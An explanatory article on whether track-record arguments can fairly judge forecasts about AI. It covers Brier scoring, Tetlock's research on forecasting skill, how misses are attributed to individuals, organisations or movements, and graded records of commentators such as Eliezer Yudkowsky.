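# Attributing AI forecasts to individuals, organisations or whole movements

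## What a track record is and whose it can be

A track record is the set of past forecasts by one source, compared with what happened. A track-record argument moves from that record to a verdict on trust: the source forecast well or badly before, so it deserves more or less belief now. People reason this way about weather services, fund managers and doctors. In the 2020s they have also come to reason this way about artificial intelligence (AI), where one broad camp fears that advanced systems could do catastrophic harm and another doubts it. Each camp says that events have already refuted the other. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's set of interviews from 2025, quotes the venture capitalist David Sacks, who became the Trump administration's AI czar: "The Doomer narratives were wrong." ("Doomer" is the usual, mostly unfriendly word for someone in the first camp.)

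Sacks judged a whole camp. Other critics go through one commentator's missed dates, or one company's announcements, and judge only that commentator or company. Whether any of these arguments works depends on whose record the forecasts belong to.

### The form of the argument

Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. A source made forecasts about questions whose answers people now know.
2. Compared with those answers, the forecasts earn a score.
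3. So the source is more likely, or less likely, to be right in what it claims today.

Judging people by their track records takes no expertise, which is part of the appeal. In *Experts*, a study of how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, the philosopher Goldman (2001) suggests that past records may be the best evidence laypeople have. He gives the example of a claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether that was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day can check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such claims right must know something, even if the onlooker cannot follow how they know it.

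The third step is the weak one. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) distinguishes the accuracy of a single forecast from skill, a lasting trait of the forecaster that nobody observes directly. It borrows an equation from the theory of mental tests, X = T + E, where X is the observed score, T is the forecaster's true skill and E is error. The score is a fair guide to skill only under certain conditions. For instance, everyone must answer the same questions, or the scorer must adjust for differences in difficulty. The scorer must also account for timing, because a forecast made a week before the answer arrives is easier than one made three months before. In tournaments, where researchers can make such adjustments, people with accurate records tend to stay accurate.

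But T is a trait of whoever made the forecasts. If the score comes from one source and the conclusion is about another, the equation gives no information about the second source, and step three does not follow. The argument can still work with an extra premise that the same people did the work, that both sources used the same method, or that one copied the other. People who make track-record arguments about AI rarely state such a premise.

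Financial regulators have written rules on who can claim a track record, because fund managers change jobs and want to take their results along. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally holds that performance data belongs to the firm and not to its professionals, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. A firm may still advertise results from elsewhere if it meets four conditions, which the SEC set out in the Federal Register's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021). Whoever was primarily responsible for the old results must now manage accounts at the advertising firm. The old accounts must be similar enough to the new ones for the results to be relevant. The firm must show all the accounts that were managed in a similar way, unless leaving some out doesn't materially improve the figures. It must also disclose that the results came from another entity. *Private Fund Advisers*,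 by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the SEC's reason, which is that a borrowed record may imply that an adviser achieved results for which other people were responsible. Applied to forecasts instead of accounts, these conditions make a decent checklist for arguments about AI, although nobody enforces one there.

### Person, organisation, movement

The unit of attribution is the person, organisation or movement that a forecast counts for or against. An organisation, such as a company, research institute or newspaper, has a list of members and someone with authority to speak for it. A movement is a loose community with a shared outlook but no formal membership or authorised spokesperson. Neither camp in the AI debate has a list of members, so anyone who scores a camp is scoring one or more movements.

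One forecast can count towards the track records of an individual, an organisation and a movement, as this invented case shows. Joan Pell works at the Harrow Institute, which studies the risks of AI. One Sunday she writes on her personal blog that AI is about to destroy a great many jobs, and gives a 70% chance that the official US unemployment rate will reach 8% in at least one month before January 2029. The rate does not reach 8% in any month before then.

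The miss plainly belongs in Pell's record. She chose the event and the number, and readers can bear this in mind the next time she says 70%. A critic of Harrow might add that Harrow hired her for this kind of judgement and paid for the research behind it. Harrow will answer that nobody there reviewed the post and that the economist in the next office thought the figure absurd, though it might well have mentioned the post in its next fundraising letter if unemployment had reached 8%. A columnist then writes that "the doomers predicted mass unemployment". That is fair only if a good number of other people in the movement already held a view like Pell's. Many people in the movement may never have heard of her, or may worry about losing control of AI systems and have no opinion about jobs.

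The forecast and its score are the same in each case, but the score bears on a different range of present claims: Pell's next forecast, Harrow's next report, or everything that anyone worried about AI now says. The same is true of forecasts by AI sceptics. If a bank analyst who thinks AI is a bubble blogs that a leading AI company will probably go bankrupt by 2029, and it does not, the miss could be attributed to the analyst, the bank or sceptics in general.

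The movement's ledger also has a counting problem. If 500 people repost Pell's 70%, it is unclear whether the movement has made 500 forecasts or one. Goldman's treatment of followers helps here. Suppose X believes a hypothesis H and Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A blind follower of X will agree with X whether X is right or wrong. The probability of agreement is 1 in both cases, so the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman was writing about current opinions, but the same reasoning applies to track records. If 500 people blindly repeat one forecast, their repetitions together count as one correct or incorrect forecast.

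Copying can also make track records a less reliable guide to who the experts are. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists trying to work out the bias of a coin, with everyone's past accuracy correct and public. When the scientists shifted their beliefs towards those of the best scorers, the group settled too early on the opinions of a few. It became less accurate, and worse at recognising its real experts, than when the scientists only kept score. This toy model shows only that the problem can arise, but it arose under better conditions than any public debate offers.

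### What makes a forecast scorable

Pell's forecast has a date, a probability and an event that people can agree did or did not happen. Forecasting tournaments require all three, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock explains in *Edge Master Class 2015*. The 2022 forum post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* adds two requirements for the record as a whole. The forecaster must register the forecasts in advance and make enough of them to rule out a fluke or a favourable selection. Its example of someone who fails them is a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can say when, and claims after every fall in the market to have predicted it.

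The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. For each question, take the stated probability f, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A lower score is better. Pell said 70% and the event did not happen, so she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. If it had happened, she would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* notes that someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

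So 0.49 looks poor. But a forecaster whose 70% judgements are exactly right will still collect 0.49 three times in ten, for a long-run average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A single miss at 70% is weak evidence against Pell, let alone against her employer. Nor would bravado have helped her. If the true chance is 70% and she announces 100%, she scores 0 seven times in ten and 1 the other three, an average of 0.30. The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted this property. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed. (The original version runs from 0 to 2, so its figures are double the modern ones.)

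Calibration, a related idea, is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If someone is well calibrated, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier's paper includes a set of 85 rain forecasts that was poorly calibrated. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is reasonable. But when the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but was far too confident when predicting rain.

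Good calibration alone is not very useful, though. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. They would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, compared with roughly 0.10 for the actual forecaster, who distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones.

Training slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warn against comparing Brier scores from different samples, because some sets of events are more uncertain than others whatever the forecaster does. Huang makes a similar point about a top scientist who takes on only very hard questions and so has a worse record than a lesser one. This is a serious problem in the AI debate because the camps seldom answer the same questions. If one person forecasts when machines will write good software and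 another forecasts the profits of AI companies, the lower Brier score would not show who is the better forecaster.

### Why most public statements about AI fall short

Most AI forecasts don't include a probability, so they can't be given a Brier score. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor gathered a convenience sample of public statements about AI and graded twelve that had come due. Only one included a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. None did, so his forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, the square of 0.6.

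The others need interpretation before anyone can score them. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year, and Taylor graded this mostly false. How bad the miss was depends on the probability Musk had in mind, which he never gave. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?* (Tetlock 2016) lists the ranges of probability behind everyday phrases, and "it's probable" covers anything from 0.55 to 0.90. Musk's sentence therefore scores between 0.30 and 0.81. "It might happen" is even vaguer, with a range of 0.09 to 0.64, so a listener can take it as a near-dismissal or as a prediction.

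In other cases, it is unclear whether the predicted event happened. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor marked this "False in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines was not a relevant measure. Someone who thought lines were the natural measure might have marked it differently. Even forecasters who intend their predictions to be checked have this problem. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster returned to a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved a series of theorems, the prediction seemed obviously wrong, but on a closer look the outcome was more ambiguous.

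Some of the vagueness is innocent. *Beware boasting* suggests that people picture the arrival of human-level AI so vividly that they assume everyone will recognise it, so they don't define it. But forecasters also have an incentive to be vague. Tetlock describes high-status pundits as skilled at seeming to make bold predictions while leaving out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. The March 2026 forum post *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* complains of the same incentive among AI experts, and adds that the most influential voices often make their predictions in interviews and podcasts, outside any platform that would score them. One notable exception is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025. The person behind *AI 2027 Tracker*, which checks that scenario against events, found most earlier AI forecasting so vague that forecasters could claim to be right whatever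 happened.

To score a forecast made in words, someone has to turn it into numbers and decide what would have counted as correct. They usually do this after the outcome is known, and they often favour one side of the debate. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) starts from the same complaint about political experts, whose factions each insist on grading their own performance.

### The two camps

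People concerned about AI hold that it could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Many of them expect the danger to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever humans can. Some are forecasters of AI progress, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author on *AI 2027*, which gave 2028 as a rough median for an AI that outperforms the best company engineers at coding. Others are alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Others, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, want governments to halt the development of the most advanced systems. One person can be all of these, but the claims are separate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". If AGI arrives ten years later than a forecaster predicted, that counts against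 the forecaster but hardly counts against Russell's view. Concerned people also disagree about dates. In Taylor's collection, David Krueger expects "the real AI" in about five years, and Kokotajlo expects strong AGI in five to ten.

The sceptical camp is at least as mixed. Some sceptics doubt the capabilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of a set list of tasks, and Taylor graded that correct. Others expect the investment boom to collapse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that the technology matters but expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. A fourth group, often labelled "AI ethics", criticises present harms. According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, these critics tend to think that people overstate the pace of progress and that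 talk of AGI distracts from immediate threats, yet they favour regulation, as most of the concerned do. A sudden jump in what AI can do would count against those who doubt the capabilities, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow effects. A stock-market crash would support the forecast of a collapse in investment, but it would not show what AI can do.

Some people fit neither camp. Accelerationists, who think AI is moving too slowly and fear that regulation will stifle it, reject the concerned camp's fears but often share its expectation of rapid progress. When one of them wrongly predicts AGI within a year or two, a careless critic can easily count the error against the concerned camp. Company heads are even harder to place. Amodei builds advanced AI and also warns about it, so a critic could count the failed forecast about code against Anthropic, the industry's optimists,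 or the concerned camp.

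## The case for scoring individuals: Tetlock's research on forecasting skill

Scoring only Amodei's own forecasts is one way to avoid the question of which camp he belongs to. The best evidence for this approach comes from Tetlock, who has been collecting and scoring other people's probabilities since the 1980s. The case for scoring individuals requires forecasting skill to last, since otherwise a good record is only a run of luck. It also requires skill to vary a good deal among people who share an outlook. If nearly all the good forecasters were conservatives, for example, their outlook would deserve much of the credit.

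### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's first large study ran for almost 20 years and became the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made a living from commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. He asked them whether apartheid would end peacefully, whether Quebec would leave Canada and whether the dot-com bubble would burst. Questions typically offered three outcomes, and Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three, so 6, 3 and 1 meant probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

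This format explains why accounts of the study disagree about its size. In an article he co-wrote, Tetlock gives almost 28,000 predictions, whereas ayjay (2010) quotes 82,361 in *the dismal performance*. The larger number counts each probability separately. Dividing it by three gives about 27,450 forecasts, or nearly 100 per expert.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well someone gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years in their field. They scored barely better than an imaginary chimp that gave every outcome 33%. They did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models.

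Many reviewers remembered only the comparison between experts and a dart-throwing chimp. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, object that the study never showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing. According to Collins, the economist Bryan Caplan complains instead that offering only three sensible answers helps the chimp a lot, because it rules out absurd predictions such as the economy growing by a million per cent.

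Some experts forecast much better than others. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, Tetlock reports that the best forecasters did not cluster by left and right or by academic school, although partisans had expected them to. According to Collins, neither years of experience nor working within one's own specialism separated good forecasters from bad ones.

The opening chapter also mentions a split between "doomsters" and "boomsters", which closely resembles the AI debate. But the passage is about opinions of good judgement, not scores. Tetlock found little agreement between liberals and conservatives, realists and idealists, or doomsters and boomsters on who had good judgement or what it was. The study's general result about schools of thought is still relevant to AI, but this passage doesn't show that optimists and pessimists forecast equally well.

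### Foxes and hedgehogs

Forecasting skill did vary with the experts' style of reasoning, which Tetlock described using two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, draw on several traditions and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, although hedgehogs have more of the tenacity that the media like in a pundit.

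Part of the difference lay in how people reacted to being wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, determines how much a surprise should change someone's confidence, given how likely they had earlier said the event would be under rival views of the world. Foxes made about 59% of the change the theorem required, and hedgehogs about 19%. If the theorem required confidence in a favoured theory to fall from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in a theory after it had failed.

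Many forecasters also excused their errors by saying that their forecast had nearly come true, but almost none of them made the same allowance for a rival's near miss. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these excuses, and the gap between hedgehogs and foxes remained. Some hedgehogs said the questions covered too short a period and that they would be right in the long run. But the hedgehogs held a wide range of ideologies, and as Collins notes, only a few of them could be right about the long run.

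That variety matters for attribution. Someone who knows only that a commentator is a Marxist or a free-marketeer doesn't know whether the commentator is a fox. (Averaging many hedgehogs' forecasts removed much of their disadvantage, but that is no help to a person listening to one of them.)

Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts to break the Quebec question into scenarios, with separate probabilities for different combinations of election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Their probabilities had added up to 1 on the simple question, but across the scenarios they added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09. When the experts then scaled their numbers back down to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. So even one person's record on short questions may not carry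 over to long, branching scenarios.

The fox and hedgehog labels have also predicted accuracy less well in later research. In the next tournament Tetlock helped to run, participants rated themselves on a five-point scale from fox to hedgehog, and the ratings did not significantly predict accuracy. People may be bad at recognising their own style, or one question may be too crude a test. Either way, labelling a commentator a fox does not replace scoring the commentator's forecasts.

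### The Good Judgment Project

*Expert Political Judgment* showed that forecasters differ in accuracy, and a much larger project then tested whether the differences last. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament among university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their volunteers.

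The project was also a set of experiments. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. Some volunteers worked alone, some alone but with a view of the spread of other people's forecasts, and others in teams. A separate group traded in a prediction market. Everyone could revise a forecast until the question closed. Volunteers who answered enough questions received the same pay regardless of accuracy, although leader boards displayed the best scores.

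After the first year the researchers put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters. The top 2% of any group will include some lucky people along with the skilled ones, but the superforecasters' scores did not fall back to the average in the second year, as they should have if luck was all they had. In the first week that a question was open, superforecasters averaged 0.25 on the original 0-to-2 Brier scale, compared with 0.46 for untrained people working alone. By the last week the averages were 0.07 and 0.26.

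The same pattern appears among ordinary participants. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 non-superforecasters who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions each. Once 25 questions had closed, they picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The selection was rough, because these people had answered only about 15 of the questions on average. Even so, the best group outperformed the worst by an average of more than half a standard deviation over the next 174 questions. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on the others.

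*Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner, reports that the correlation between one year's performance and the next year's was about 0.65 across all forecasters, and that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. With luck alone, the correlation would have been close to zero, and only about 2% of superforecasters would have made the top 2% again. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written mainly by Kokotajlo years before *AI 2027*, also reports both figures.

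The equation X = T + E, in which an observed score is true skill plus error, gives the 0.65 a more exact meaning. Suppose that errors in different years are independent and equally large on average. Then

correlation between two years = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something is spread across people. On these assumptions, lasting differences between forecasters make up about 65% of the spread in one year's scores, and luck and other passing influences make up the rest. That is a lot of skill for a field in which some scholars had expected to find none.

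It also means that a third of any unusual result should disappear the next year, so forecasters who beat the average by two standard deviations one year should beat it by only about 1.3 the next. Yet according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters did not slip back towards the average in either of the next two years. Luck surely played some part in the first year's selection, so something must have improved these people enough to make up for it, and the elite teams are the most likely explanation.

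### How much of the record is personal

The main objection to treating the superforecasters' results as a measure of individual talent is that they worked in elite teams, and nobody can say how much the teams added. The researchers did not leave a matched group of equally good forecasters to work alone. They describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

Ordinary teams and training also improved accuracy. The researchers assigned people to them at random, so the benefit can't have come from better forecasters choosing to join. In Mellers, Stone and colleagues' analysis, team membership correlated with accuracy at 0.30, compared with 0.23 for a standard intelligence test, about 0.20 for political knowledge, 0.17 for training and only 0.10 for a questionnaire on open-mindedness. Teams had an advantage in all four years of the project. Effort mattered too. Mellers, Tetlock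 and colleagues found that how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy.

Volunteers who were in a team or had probability training in the first year generally kept that arrangement in the second, so part of the 65% that looks like personal skill may be the lasting benefit of good teammates and a 45-minute course. In the equation, T is whatever stays the same about a forecaster's results, which can include the effects of teams and training.

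Personal differences still matter, however. The volunteers took the intelligence and knowledge tests before the season began, and the researchers assigned teams and training at random, so membership of a good team cannot explain why people with higher test scores forecast better. It is sensible to credit a forecasting record to the person, but only as a record of how they did when working in a particular way. A superforecaster who leaves the team to write a newsletter loses the team's help, so readers have reason to discount the old results, though they still count for something.

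### Telling skill from luck

Forecasters in a tournament choose which questions to answer and when, so a fair measure of skill has to allow for difficulty and timing. Himmelstein and colleagues tested ways of doing this on data from a later IARPA competition, which ran in 2018 and 2019. They compared three measures of skill. The simplest adjusts each person's accuracy for the difficulty of the questions. A second also adjusts for how much time was left when the person made each forecast. The third comes from the theory of educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. In slightly simplified notation it is

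accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀) × e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error

The first two terms describe the question. The time left until the answer is known is t, b₀ is the expected accuracy when the answer is still far off, b₁ is the expected accuracy at the last moment, and b₂ sets how quickly accuracy moves from b₀ to b₁. The forecaster's skill, θ, is multiplied by λ because some questions separate good forecasters from bad ones more sharply than others do. A question that nearly everybody gets right, for example, does little to separate them.

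The researchers then compared past performance with psychological tests as predictors of accuracy. Before the forecasting began, participants had taken tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. For someone with no record, the researchers had only those tests and basic background details. As questions closed, they repeatedly re-estimated everyone's skill and checked how well each kind of information predicted accuracy on questions still to come. The percentages below are the share of the lasting differences between forecasters that their models explained.

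| | 2018 season | 2019 season |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Tests and background only | 14% | 11% |
| With past performance, after 80 questions | 57% | 35% |
| With past performance, after 200 questions | not available | 53% |

In both seasons, past performance had become the better predictor by the time 20 questions had closed. By then the average participant had made 36 forecasts in 2018, counting revisions, but only 9 in 2019, so 20 closed questions should not be read as 20 forecasts per person. Past performance included how many forecasts a person had made as well as how accurate they were. In 2018, the number of forecasts was the more useful measure until about 40 questions had closed, when accuracy overtook it. In 2019, when the paid workers all put in similar amounts of effort, accuracy was the most useful measure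 from the start.

The scoring method also mattered. After 80 questions in 2018, a model using the simplest measure of skill explained 34% of the differences. Adjusting for timing raised this to 41%, and the full model reached 57%. In a separate check on held-back questions, the timing-adjusted measure did about as well as the one in the full model, and both beat the simplest measure. So most of the benefit comes from adjusting for difficulty and timing in some reasonable way. Critics who list a commentator's hits and misses seldom adjust for difficulty or timing.

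A forecaster's past performance is a better guide to accuracy than credentials. Education was the best background predictor among the 2018 volunteers, but it did not help predict accuracy among the 2019 workers, few of whom had a degree. On the held-back questions, predictions based only on tests and background had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual accuracy in both seasons, while those based only on past performance reached 0.41 in the first season and 0.55 in the second. Even at 0.55, many forecasters with good records do worse than expected. Himmelstein and colleagues caution that their questions were specialised and sometimes odd, so results in other fields could differ.

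### Too few forecasts

These methods need more scorable forecasts than most pundits ever provide. Suppose Ann and Bob each make ten forecasts at 70%. Ann is well calibrated, so each of her events has a 70% chance of happening. Bob is overconfident, and his events have only a 50% chance. Ann will still get five or fewer right about 15% of the time, and Bob will get seven or more right about 17% of the time, so a critic could easily mistake one for the other. With 100 forecasts each, roughly the number Tetlock's experts supplied, a critic who drew the line at 60 correct would misjudge either of them less than 3% of the time.

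The example is too generous to real commentators, because it assumes that their forecasts are independent. Forecasts about AI often turn out right or wrong together. Someone who makes ten predictions in January that all depend on progress slowing down has in effect made one large bet, and a single surprise can make all ten wrong. Taylor's collection of AI predictions contains only one stated probability, which shows how far most people are from having even ten.

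Tetlock's research supports scoring individuals more strongly than it supports most of the judgements people make about them. It shows that scores can reveal a lasting skill when forecasters answer enough of the same questions. Three famous predictions are not enough to show whether a commentator in any camp is a good or bad forecaster.

### Forecasts over decades

The other large gap is in how far ahead the forecasts look. Many of the disputed claims about AI concern the next ten or twenty years, but questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. In the competition that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, the averages were 68 and 87 days. In a passage of *Superforecasting* that AI Impacts quotes, Tetlock concedes that there is no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the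 excruciatingly obvious". In his early research, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years out. Old long-range forecasts are little help in settling whether people can predict that far ahead, because Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that they were often too imprecise to judge.

Tetlock did have a few long-range forecasts that were precise enough to score. As a sideline to his first study, he had asked small groups of people in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years away. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last forecast period ended in 2022. They chose things that change slowly so that the questions would be hard but not hopeless. Forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. India, Pakistan and North Korea did. The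 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, of which nine happened within 25 years.

Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than well-educated people from other fields, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 respectively on the modern scale. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change for the period, which is impressive because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

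Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders. They scored 0.097 and non-specialists scored 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain, though both groups beat the average rate. Errors about borders also grew with the length of the forecast period, about two and a half times faster than errors about nuclear weapons.

These results come from very few forecasters. Thirteen people answered in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 answered in 1997, of whom 11 specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in borders. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to use a scale that jumped from 0 to 10%, which is too coarse for rare events. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they made skill easier to find by choosing easy questions in a placid period of history. They present their result as little more than a counterexample to the view that long-range forecasting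 is always futile.

The study compared specialists with non-specialists, so it also doesn't show whether people with good records on questions lasting a few months are still good at 25 years, which is the question that matters most for individual track records. A superforecaster's views on AI in 2045 may well deserve extra weight, but no experiment has yet measured how much.

In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out in that decade. In that case the specialists did worse, scoring 0.85 against 0.73 for the rest (lower scores are better). A person who gives a disaster a very low probability will have the best record in every year without one. The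 same applies to AI catastrophes, so sceptics can build up a lead on such questions whether the risk is negligible or merely small.

For events like these, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily. If an event happens, the score is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave it, and lower is again better. Suppose one person gave a war a 1% chance, another gave it 10%, and it broke out. Their Brier scores would be fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 2.3.

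## Two AI commentators graded by name: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ed Zitron

Famous commentators on AI rarely give the probabilities that these scores need, but people still grade them. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu did the same for Ed Zitron, whose newsletter and podcast present the AI boom as a bubble. Luu chose Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. Both graders acknowledged the weaknesses of their evidence.

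### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, "Death with Dignity", that treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought it had alarmed people mainly because of who wrote it, since it contained little new argument. In his view, other people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He also took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

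His two clearest examples are old forecasts, and neither came true. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it deliberately and that extinction would follow by default. That fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its original aim was to build a safe superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived. In about 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team to produce an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

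Garfinkel calls his next three examples somewhat disputable. The most important is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement using a few deep insights and modest computing power to write a program that would rewrite itself, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated content mattered more. Garfinkel sides with Hanson, though he notes that Hanson also praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. In the second example, Yudkowsky recalls having put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the case for it still had large gaps. In the third, from 2016, Yudkowsky relied on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from a theorem about rational preferences, and which later critics found weak.

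Garfinkel's last complaint is that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. Garfinkel labelled the whole list "cherry-picked", said that a fuller survey would surely look better, and gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something. This caution was sensible, because his main text describes Yudkowsky as entertaining economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, while a footnote quotes Yudkowsky as saying that this "doesn't sound right" except at the tail end of a process lasting years.

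### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered Garfinkel point by point. He said he could write a more damaging post of this kind about any other central figure in effective altruism, the movement on whose forum the post appeared. If so, the list is nearly worthless as evidence, for the same reason that a blind follower's agreement is. It counts against Yudkowsky only if

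P(such a list exists | he is unusually overconfident) > P(such a list exists | he is no more overconfident than his peers).

Anyone who has published bold opinions for 25 years has been wrong often enough to fill a list, so both probabilities are close to 1. Garfinkel later replied that the kind of miss matters. He wrote that it is very unusual for someone that young to conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation and devote years to the problem. The nanotechnology forecast also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends mostly on that one early forecast.

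Habryka thought that forecast was too old to count. He compared using it to digging up someone's school essays, and listed some of his own teenage beliefs, such as that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within the year. Yudkowsky has also disavowed his early work. Another commenter agreed that 20 years is a good reason to discount a forecast, but didn't think disavowing it after it fails is one, because then everyone could erase their failures from their record. That seems right. Skill can change, and the tournament evidence that it lasts covers only a few years. An explanation of what went wrong would help more than a disavowal, and Habryka quoted a passage that he read as such an explanation. Garfinkel had found nothing in which Yudkowsky applied the lesson to his forecasts about AI.

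The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach. He argued that people with cleaner records than Yudkowsky's have mostly never made a big claim, and that for anyone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but he treated whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight as a separate question. Suppose someone in 2020 had given a 50% chance to full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, though not to anywhere near 50%. The person would have noticed something that others had missed, but 50% would probably still have been too high.

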